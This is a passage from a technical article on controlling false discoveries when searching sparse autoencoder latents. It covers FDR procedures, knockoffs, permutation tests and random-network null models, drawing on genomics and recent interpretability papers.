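A common way to estimate $\hat{\pi}_0$ is to count the large p-values, because real effects rarely produce them. Two of the ten p-values are above 0.5. P-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about two more should lie below 0.5. That gives an estimated four true null hypotheses out of ten, or $\hat{\pi}_0$ = 0.4. The sixth result then has a q-value of 0.06, and the method keeps six results. An estimate based on two p-values is too unreliable to use in practice, but the estimate is much steadier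 with thousands of tests.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is stricter. It runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with $q$ divided by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.93 for ten tests and about 11 for 32,768 latents. It keeps only one result in the ten-test example, but Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that it limits the FDR under any form of correlation.

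All these methods describe a whole list, and the results at the bottom of a list are less certain than those at the top. The local false discovery rate, which the statistician Bradley Efron developed, is the probability that one particular result is false given its test statistic $z$:

$$\text{fdr}(z) = \frac{\pi_0\, f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

Here $f_0$ is the distribution of the statistic when the null hypothesis is true, and $f$ is its distribution over all the tests. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 latents have no real difference, and 300 latents have a p-value below 0.001. About nine of the 300, or 3%, are false discoveries. If 18 more latents have p-values between 0.001 and 0.002, about nine of those, or half, are also false discoveries, but the FDR of the longer list is still only about 6%.

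Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, endorses using the ordinary FDR to choose the list of discoveries and the local FDR to show how certain each entry is. The local FDR is harder to estimate because it needs whole distributions instead of counts, and ten p-values are too few to estimate it.

### Why genomics adopted the FDR

Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. At a level of 0.05, three differences were significant under the Bonferroni correction. The new procedure added a fourth, lower mortality, which had a p-value of 0.0095. They also described a problem that fits genomics better, in which researchers screen many candidates and then retest the promising ones. Researchers doing such a search want to avoid missing real effects, and they can accept a few false leads as long as these do not take up most of the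 follow-up work.

Storey and Tibshirani wrote for studies, such as expression studies, in which researchers test thousands of genes and expect a number of real differences. If 2,000 genes differ between tumours and healthy tissue, a method that tries to avoid even one false discovery will discard many of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is now the default in DESeq2, edgeR and limma, the three main programs for differential expression. Together the programs have more than 150,000 citations, according to *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025).

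Genome-wide association studies mostly kept to family-wise control. Their usual threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ comes from a Bonferroni correction. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) estimated a similar threshold, $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$, by shuffling people's disease status in real British data. Shuffling removes any true associations but keeps the correlations between variants, so the threshold takes those correlations into account.

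The right error control for a search through latents depends on how the results will be used. A researcher who wants 50 candidates for further experiments can accept five false ones, but one who wants a single latent to monitor a model for deception can't accept a false one and should use family-wise control.

Either method would improve on keeping the top of a ranking. In the earlier example, the top 200 of 32,768 latents had p-values up to about 0.006 even though the groups did not differ. For the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to keep 200 latents at a level of 0.05, the 200th smallest p-value must be at most 200 × 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0003. The 200th p-value in the example is about 20 times too large, and in most searches where the groups do not differ, the procedure would keep nothing.

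Some interpretability papers now use these corrections. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests three ways of interfering with a circuit in each of six models, and 14 of the 18 p-values stay below 0.05 after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The correction covers only these 18 final tests, not any earlier search for the parts of the circuit.

*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) applies Bonferroni to the whole SAE dictionary, although most latents never activate on its simple test videos of a moving ball. Including these silent latents is safe but makes the threshold stricter than necessary. Researchers can usually leave them out without raising the risk of false discoveries, as long as the rule for dropping them does not use the group labels.

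### When the tests are correlated

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but the expression levels of genes that work together rise and fall together, so tests on those genes are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli later proved that the original procedure still limits the FDR under one form of positive dependence. Roughly, the condition is that a higher value of one test statistic never makes high values of the others less likely.

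But the FDR is an average over many possible data sets, and a single study has only one. Kanduri and colleagues shuffled the group labels in real data, so that every discovery was false. In DNA methylation data (chemical marks on the DNA), the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found nothing in more than 95% of the shuffled data sets, but in some of the others it reported up to 20% of all the sites tested. Shuffled RNA sequencing data also sometimes gave very long lists of false discoveries. In a data set of about 65 metabolites, which are more strongly correlated, the procedure sometimes reported about 85% of them.

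One chance imbalance between groups can affect many tests. If a random split puts more people with an infection in one group, hundreds of immune genes will differ together. Similarly, if one set of documents happens to contain more contracts, every latent that responds to legal language may pass. A long list of latents whose labels fit together is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Kanduri and colleagues found that the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure gave fewer and less extreme lists of this kind, but also missed more real effects. In an earlier comparison that they cite, it detected 30% fewer real effects than Benjamini-Hochberg. Few biologists seem willing to accept this loss. Among recent DNA methylation papers that named one of three common corrections, fewer than 2% used Benjamini-Yekutieli.

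Guo, Li and Chen (2026) apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to SAE latents in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and point to two known effects of training that make latents correlated. In feature splitting, several latents each represent part of one feature. In absorption, a specific latent replaces a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for animals might not activate on the word "dog" because a separate dog latent does. Absorption can make two latents negatively correlated, in which case the proof for positive dependence may not apply.

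Splitting also distorts what the FDR measures. Suppose two sets of text differ in one real feature, which the SAE has split into 50 latents, and a search reports all 50 and five unrelated false discoveries. Only 9% of the list is false, which meets a 10% target, but five of its six separate ideas are wrong. The 50 copies also make it easier for false discoveries to enter the list, because the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off for the 51st result is about 25 times as high as for the second.

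### Allowing a few false discoveries

Carlson's method for finding differences between texts makes no assumptions about how latents are correlated. It limits the probability of $k$ or more false discoveries, for a $k$ the researcher chooses. When $k = 1$, this probability is the family-wise error rate, and a larger $k$ allows more discoveries.

The cut-off comes from a simulation that keeps the correlations between latents. Carlson first subtracts each latent's average from its value in every document, which removes any real effect. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program then draws a random weight for each document and multiplies all of that document's values by it. Because the latents in a document share a weight, those that are usually active together also move together in the simulation. The program recomputes all the test statistics and records the $k$-th largest. The cut-off is the value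 that this $k$-th largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of rounds.

The first application uses an experiment about opposition to defunding the police. Participants learned that another person had joined a campaign against defunding. For some, the person's tweet offered "social cover" by citing an evidence-based article as a reason for joining. All participants then explained in their own words why they thought the person had joined. Carlson ran the 1,033 answers through an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and tested 12,005 latents.

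With $k = 1$, the method found two latents, both about articles. They were active in 13 percentage points more of the answers when the tweet offered social cover. With $k = 5$, it found 11 latents. One responds to words such as "might" and "could", and was active in 13 percentage points fewer of the answers with social cover. This suggests people speculated more about the person's motives when the tweet gave no reason.

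The guarantee for the longer list is fairly weak, because it allows four of the 11 discoveries to be false. A rough estimate puts the false share at only about 11%. The smallest test statistic on the list was 3.89, and chance alone would produce about 1.2 statistics at least that large in 12,005 tests. The discoveries also overlap, since seven of the 11 labels mention articles.

In the second application, 503 Americans completed the sentence "High inflation is caused by...". Carlson removed the half of the latents that are most often active in general text and tested whether each of the remaining 3,915 had zero probability of being active in an answer. With $k = 5$, the method made 818 discoveries.

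This number means little, because Carlson had already removed latents that were never active in the answers. Each of the 3,915 was therefore active at least once, so none can have a probability of zero, and no discovery could be false. The confidence intervals are more useful, because they give a range for how common each topic is. For example, a latent for excess money supply was active in an estimated 21–35% of answers, and one for inflation or rising prices in 39–55%.

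Carlson's guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as the number of documents grows. The proof requires that

$$\frac{k^8 \log^5(pn)}{n} \to 0$$

where $n$ is the number of documents, $p$ is the number of latents, and the data are bounded, as they are here. For the police experiment, this quantity is about 1,100 even with $k = 1$. Conditions of this kind are often much stricter than a method needs in practice, so the high value does not show that Carlson's results are wrong. But it means that the proof gives little assurance at this sample size. Running the method many times on the same answers with shuffled treatment labels would show how often it makes false discoveries.

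### Does a latent differ, or does it add anything?

The overlapping article latents raise a question that no correction for the number of tests can answer. All of them may really differ between the groups, while a researcher who knows one of them learns almost nothing from the others. Statisticians separate these two possibilities by using different null hypotheses:

$$\text{marginal: } Z_j \perp Y \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } Z_j \perp Y \mid Z_{-j}$$

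Here $Z_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $Y$ is the type of text, $Z_{-j}$ denotes the activations of all the other latents, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". The marginal null hypothesis is that the latent's activation has no relationship with the type of text. The conditional null hypothesis is that the latent's activation adds no information about the type of text once the other latents' activations are known.

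Suppose two latents are active in the same 60% of deceptive answers and the same 10% of honest ones. A marginal test will easily find both. But once one latent is known, the other adds no information about whether an answer is deceptive, so both conditional null hypotheses are true, and a perfect conditional test would report neither. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the SAE has no latent related to deception.

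Near-duplicates cause almost the same problem. If the two latents agree on 980 of 1,000 answers, only the other 20 can show whether one adds information beyond the other, whereas the marginal test can use all 1,000. A penalized regression may also give nearly all the weight to one latent, and which one gets it can depend on small chance differences in the data.

Contrastive selection, Carlson's tests and ordinary differential expression are all marginal. Marginal tests suit a researcher who wants to know how two sets of text differ. A conditional test is better for finding a short list without repetition, but its result depends on which other latents are in the analysis. Adding a near-duplicate of a discovered latent to the dictionary can make that latent a non-discovery, even though the model and the texts have not changed.

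Geneticists have the same problem with correlated neighbouring variants, so they often report a region of the genome instead of a single variant. A researcher could likewise group near-duplicate latents and test each group as one unit. This would also keep a feature split across 50 latents from counting as 50 discoveries.

### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs are a method for testing conditional null hypotheses while limiting the FDR. The method gives every variable a synthetic copy that cannot contain any extra information about the outcome, then tests whether the original predicts the outcome better than its copy. Candès and colleagues published this version, model-X knockoffs, in 2018, and geneticists have since applied it to whole-genome sequencing data, for example in *Identification of putative causal loci in whole-genome sequencing data via knockoff statistics*.

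The first step is to generate the copies without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of variables with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. For example, if latent A is often active with latent B, the copy of A must be related to B in the same way.

Next, the researcher fits one model that predicts the outcome from all the originals and copies. Each variable gets a score for how much more the model relies on the original than on the copy. With regression coefficients, the usual score is

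$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of the original and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ that of the copy. If the original adds no information given the other variables, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative. A variable that does add information should tend to have a positive score.

This symmetry makes it possible to estimate the number of false discoveries without p-values. If ten variables have scores of −0.2 or below, about ten uninformative variables probably have scores of 0.2 or above. The version called knockoff+ uses the smallest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

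$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -\tau\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \geq \tau\}\right)} \leq q$$

and selects every variable with a score of at least $\tau$. The extra 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee hold in samples of any size. It also means that, with $q = 0.1$, the method selects either at least ten variables or none.

Making the copies is the difficult part, because an exact guarantee requires the true joint distribution of the variables. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) explains that if the distribution is wrong, an original and its copy are only approximately interchangeable. Geneticists have good statistical models of how variants follow one another along a chromosome, but nobody has a comparable model for the latents of an SAE.

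### Knockoffs for sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 data set as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity, made a knockoff of each, and fitted a penalized logistic regression to the originals and knockoffs together. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The knockoff+ formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or below.

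The scores suggest that at least some of the latents carry information about sentiment. If none did and the copies were perfect, about half the scores would be positive, but 332 of the 512 were. Several of the paper's broader claims are less well supported.

The paper states that the FDR guarantee holds regardless of the underlying distribution, but the proof requires the copies to be interchangeable with the latents, and they are not. The copies come from a normal distribution with the same means and approximately the same covariances as the latents, whereas latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the top-ranked latents was active on only 5% of inputs, while its copy would be nonzero on almost all of them and often negative.

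This may matter less than it seems. *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019) tested normal copies on data that took almost only the values −2, 0 and 2, and the FDR was still well controlled. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) used normal copies of HIV mutation data, which are categorical rather than continuous, and found the FDR near or below its target in almost all cases. They also proved that such copies limit the FDR in large samples for some scores that depend only on means and covariances. But scores from a logistic regression depend on more than those, and Fan and colleagues suspect that such scores need copies that match the data in more respects.

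Near-duplicate latents can also reduce the test's power. If latents A and B are almost identical, A's copy must be related to B just as A is, so the copy must be almost identical to A as well. A then has little chance of outscoring its copy. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on a paper about knockoffs in genetics, describes a simulation in which normal copies had no power for this reason, while copies based on a good model of the variants still worked. Enkhbayar's method also uses a single setting for how far all copies can differ from their originals, so one pair of near-duplicates can weaken the test for every latent.

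Even if the copies were good enough, the result would not show that 75% of the active latents are "noise or spurious correlations", as the paper claims. A latent can miss the threshold because its effect is small or because a near-duplicate carries the same information. The paper's own scores also suggest that at least about 150 of the active latents, or 30%, are informative. Uninformative latents should have positive and negative scores equally often, but 332 scores are positive and at most 180 are negative. The target FDR implies that about 116 of the 129 selected latents are informative, so the method probably missed dozens of others.

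The paper presents the gap between selected and unselected latents as further evidence, but a gap was inevitable because the same scores defined the groups. The reported Cohen's d is 1.79, meaning the groups' average scores differ by 1.79 times the typical spread within a group. Splitting purely random numbers from a normal distribution into the top quarter and the rest would give a Cohen's d of about 2.7.

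Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative scores, which go down to −0.445, as a sign that those latents are "actively misleading". In the theory of knockoffs, a negative score means only that the copy got a larger coefficient than the latent. An uninformative latent is equally likely to get a positive or a negative score, and the method uses the negative scores to estimate how many of its discoveries are false. A strongly negative score could also come from a poor copy, but it is not evidence that the latent is misleading about sentiment.

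The FDR is an average over repeated studies, so we also can't conclude that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false.

Finally, the 512 latents are only 1.6% of the dictionary. Choosing them by activity is fair because the choice ignores the sentiment labels, but it leaves out nearly all the rare latents, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. It also changes the test, which now checks only whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511. A selected latent might still be redundant given one of the 32,256 latents that the filter removed.

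Some of these problems have solutions. Making good copies requires activations but no labels, and researchers can produce activations for as much text as they like. Fan and colleagues cite a result that the error from using a wrong distribution can vanish if researchers learn the distribution from a large enough separate data set. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) uses a neural network to generate copies that match the data more closely than Gaussian copies do.

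*Deep Knockoffs* also describes a test of whether a given set of copies is good enough. A researcher keeps the real latents but invents the labels, for example from 50 chosen latents and random noise. The other latents then add no information about the labels, so the researcher can run the whole method, count the false discoveries and repeat with new labels. If the average share of false discoveries stays below 10%, the copies are probably adequate for labels of that kind. Enkhbayar reports no such test, though it would need no new text and no new run of the language model.

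## Null models: what a finding must beat

Correcting for multiple testing doesn't fix bad p-values. If 2% of true null hypotheses give p-values below 0.001, instead of the expected 0.1%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure will underestimate the number of false discoveries at that threshold by a factor of 20. A p-value can also be correct but based on the wrong null hypothesis. For example, a set of genes may predict survival far better than chance but no better than a random set of genes.

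Geneticists have run into both problems, and interpretability researchers now face them too. The solution to both is to run the same analysis on something that can't contain the claimed effect.

### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the group labels, as Kanduri and colleagues did to count false discoveries, can also provide the p-value itself. Statisticians call this a permutation test. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

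$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the test statistic with the real labels and $T_b$ is the statistic in shuffle $b$. If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but the samples must be interchangeable when the null hypothesis is true.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, used permutation to check DESeq2 and edgeR. Both programs assume that a gene's counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which helps them work with only two or three samples per group. The team became suspicious when the programs gave different results on 109 samples from people with melanoma, 51 taken before treatment with the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and 58 during it. At a target FDR of 5%, DESeq2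 reported 144 genes and edgeR 319, with only 36 in common.

The team then shuffled the labels 1,000 times. DESeq2 found more differentially expressed genes in the shuffled data than in the real data about 85% of the time, and edgeR did so 79% of the time. Of the 319 genes edgeR found in the real data, it also found 194 in at least half of the shuffled data sets.

The likely cause is outliers. If the model assigns one huge count a near-zero probability, the gene can get a tiny p-value whichever group that sample lands in. All the genes called significant in at least 10% of the shuffles had outliers. These errors would be hard to spot, because genes with larger estimated fold changes were more likely to be false discoveries. The false discoveries also included many immune genes, which would look convincing in a study of immunotherapy.

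Li and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for groups of more than about eight samples. It compares the order of the values instead of their size, so outliers matter less. Hejblum and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, share the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR but dispute this recommendation. They argue that it rested partly on artificial data sets in which the genes meant to show no difference did not follow the null hypothesis. Li and colleagues answered in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (2024) that this criticism does not affect the result from shuffled labels. Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, found that pulling in the extreme values before running DESeq2 or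 edgeR removes many of the false positives. So the result from shuffled labels stands, but the best replacement for standard DESeq2 and edgeR is still in dispute.

SAE latents probably need this check even more than genes do, because a typical latent is zero on most text and occasionally large. Each shuffle takes little compute, since the researcher can reuse the stored activations. The main difficulty is that the smallest possible p-value from $B$ shuffles is $1/(B+1)$, so a single latent out of 32,768 could pass a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 only after about 655,000 shuffles. An option that takes less compute is to record the largest statistic across all latents in each shuffle, and use the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed as the threshold for the whole search. Dudbridge and Gusnanto based their threshold for genetic variants on the same idea.

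### Estimating the null from the results

Efron, who developed the local false discovery rate, also proposed estimating the null distribution from the test results themselves. In theory, if a gene has no effect, its z-value (the difference in its expression between groups, measured in standard errors) should come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A researcher can't check this theory with a single test but can with thousands, because most genes probably have no effect and their z-values should show the actual null distribution.

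*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) describes the method, which fits a normal curve to the central peak of the histogram of z-values:

$$f(z) \approx \pi_0\, \varphi_{\delta_0, \sigma_0}(z) \quad \text{near } z = 0$$

Here $f$ is the distribution of all z-values, $\pi_0$ is the share of null hypotheses that are true, and $\varphi_{\delta_0, \sigma_0}$ is the empirical null, a fitted normal curve with mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$.

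Suppose the z-values of 32,768 latents have a central peak with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. Under the theoretical null, about three latents would have a z-value beyond ±3.9 by chance. Under the empirical null, 3.9 is 2.6 standard deviations from the centre, and about 305 latents would be that far out. A researcher who used the theoretical null could report hundreds of ordinary latents as discoveries.

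The method assumes that most z-values near zero come from true null hypotheses. This could fail for latents if the two sets of text differ in so many ways that nearly every latent is affected. The central peak would then contain many small but real differences, and the test would show only whether a latent differs more than most latents do, not whether it differs at all. That may still be useful. The z-values of rare latents may also be far from normally distributed, because they are based on only a handful of active documents.

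### Random genes that predict survival

Many cancer studies have argued that a biological process matters in patients because its gene signature, a set of genes whose activity reflects the process, predicts survival. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this argument on data from 295 people with breast cancer. The first three signatures it tested all significantly predicted survival, though they should be irrelevant: they reflect the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice.

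They then built random signatures, matched in size to 1,890 signatures from a public database. Of the random signatures, 77% predicted survival with p < 0.05, and 30% with p < 0.00001. Among those with over 100 genes, more than 90% reached p < 0.05. They also compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random ones of the same size. Of the published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random, and 11 were worse than the median random signature.

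The main reason is that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and growth affects much of the genome. Venet and colleagues measured growth with the 1% of genes that most closely follow PCNA, a standard marker of cell division, in healthy tissue. In the tumours, 58% of all genes correlated with this measure, so a large random set of genes almost always contains some information about growth. After they adjusted for growth, most published signatures lost much of their ability to predict survival.

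The p-values for the random signatures were correct, since these sets of genes did predict survival. But the null hypothesis was that a signature has no relationship with survival, while the researchers wanted to claim that their signature was special. To support that claim, a signature has to predict survival better than random signatures do.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* (2013) objects that the three irrelevant signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them in only one group of patients. It argues that a signature with a real biological basis will also work in other groups. Replication catches signatures that fit one data set by accident, but it doesn't catch those that predict survival only because they track growth, since growth affects survival in every group. In a second group of 380 patients, 52%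 of the database signatures still predicted survival, and the 47 published signatures ranked almost the same as before.

*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) reports that most random signatures stop being significant with an empirical p-value, while the published ones do better. Most random signatures should fail if the p-value comes from comparison with other random signatures, since only about 5% of them can fall below 0.05. The better performance of the published signatures is more informative, because it suggests that some of them contain more information than a random set.

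A researcher who claims that 20 latents detect deception could run the same check. They could draw many random sets of 20 latents that are active about as often as the original 20, then measure how well each set separates the same honest and deceptive answers.

### Choosing a null for a neural network

Researchers can randomize almost any part of a network or an SAE and rerun the analysis, which biologists can't do with a patient. Each randomization removes something different, so researchers can use each one to answer a different question.

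| Null model | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between the texts and their groups | Does this latent differ more than chance would explain? |
| Random latents from the same SAE | The reason for choosing these latents | Are the chosen latents better than others? |
| Random weights throughout the network | Everything the network learned | Does the result depend on training at all? |
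| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the layers learned, but not the vectors for individual tokens | Do the layers add anything to the tokens? |
| New random embeddings for every token | Any consistent representation of a token | Does the method find patterns even in noise? |
| An SAE with frozen random parts | Part of what the SAE learned | Does a high score require a learned dictionary? |

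A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a latent for the word "contract" can easily beat shuffled labels in a comparison of legal and medical texts, but it may fail the random-network test, because an SAE trained on a random network might also have a latent for that word.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, and demonstrates it on a version of Google's language model BERT with random weights.

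The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this untrained network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper notes that correcting for multiple testing would probably remove the correlations. The probe would still succeed, because even a random network passes on some information about which words are in the sentence.

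The paper therefore proposes a test that uses the permutation formula with random networks in place of shuffled labels. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, then counts how many random networks score at least as well. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05. With a hundred, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which is fine for one overall score but far too coarse to test thousands of latents separately.

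With 100 random networks, the test gave different results for three kinds of information:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks.
- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better.
- For the location of places, the researchers used Pythia-160M and kept its trained embeddings in the random networks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

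The sentiment result doesn't rule out that BERT represents sentiment. Words like "awful" indicate a lot about sentiment on their own, so a probe can do well without relying on the network's training. A task that can't be solved from individual words would better test what the layers compute.

The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error means the result changes with the data or random seed, or the researcher did not correct for multiple tests. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Claim mismatch means the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example showing that a probe can find sentiment and claiming that the network computes it. Null models help most with claim mismatch, and ordinary statistics help most with estimation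 error. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest problem. Null models do little to solve it, because two incompatible circuits can both do far better than a random network.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied a similar test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model but replaced the embedding with new random noise each time a token appeared.

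A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, the team showed a language model examples with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks matched the label. Labels for the trained and random models often got similar scores, especially for the larger models, while the control scored near chance.

The latents themselves were quite different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

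$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token $t$. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it stayed lower, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

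Labels can hide this difference. One latent from a random model activated on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. A researcher who read only the label might think the network had learned an abstract concept.

Random networks can produce such latents because they still turn each token into a consistent vector, and most tokens are rare. An SAE can recover this structure even if the network has learned nothing. A good label score therefore shows that a latent responds to something recognizable in the text, but not that the model learned to compute it.

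### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions that the SAE adds up are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

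The baselines nearly match ordinary SAEs on three measures. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can use a latent's label to predict when the latent is active. The baselines scored 0.87 and ordinary SAEs 0.90. Sparse probing measures how well the single best latent classifies texts, and the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, while leaving other facts about Paris intact. The baselines scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs 0.72.

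These figures do not all come from the same baseline, though. The full results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds, are more mixed:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
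| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAEs on every metric. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction that must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a new direction, while two random directions have a similarity near zero, so the soft-frozen decoder can learn a lot. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows only about 0.31 with a new direction. Causal editing scores then fell to 0.68 and probing scores to 0.64, so much of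 the performance remained.

Both decoder baselines train the encoder normally, and the encoder determines when each latent is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents are active, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the stricter test for both. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing score was 0.64, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because a random direction captures some of the information in the activations and the best of 73,728 captures more.

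SAEs with random parts can reach probing scores of 0.64 to 0.69, so a score of 0.72 is much less impressive than it looks next to 0.5. This does not show that trained and random SAEs are equivalent. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines and report the difference on each measure.

### Recovering known features

The team also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent was above 0.8.

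In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the others, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200.

This shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the true features, though how often that happens in language models is less clear. The artificial features were independent and outnumbered the dimensions 32 to 1. Song and colleagues' SAEs had to find only 80 features and matched them well. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen baselines again came close to the trained version.

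### What passing a null test leaves open

A measure that gives similar scores to trained and random systems can't show whether the trained system's latents are meaningful, so these experiments don't show that SAE latents are meaningless. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both say that they are criticizing the measures, not SAEs as such. Heap and colleagues' entropy results also show that a better measure can detect a difference that the label scores did not.

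The opposite mistake is to assume that a latent must be meaningful because it passes a null test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines this with SAEs on two Pythia models. For each latent, the researchers found the next token most over-represented where the latent was active. They accepted the link between the two if the token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. They then ran the same test on four kinds of null: a random direction, a latent's direction with its coordinates scrambled, a latent's direction with noise added, and a latent that was almost never active. None of the 16 nulls passed, so the test seemed to work well.

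To see whether the accepted latents affected the model's predictions, the researchers took the 150 most strongly linked latents from each of four SAEs. They removed each latent's contribution and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the linked token compared with other tokens:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction error where the linked token comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error. A latent passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive.

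Of the 405 latents with enough data, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about equally active but linked to other tokens. A strong link is therefore evidence that a latent affects the prediction of that token, but more than half of the accepted latents failed. The researchers changed several parts of the analysis after a first run, which had given a similar result, with 46% of latents and 7% of controls passing.

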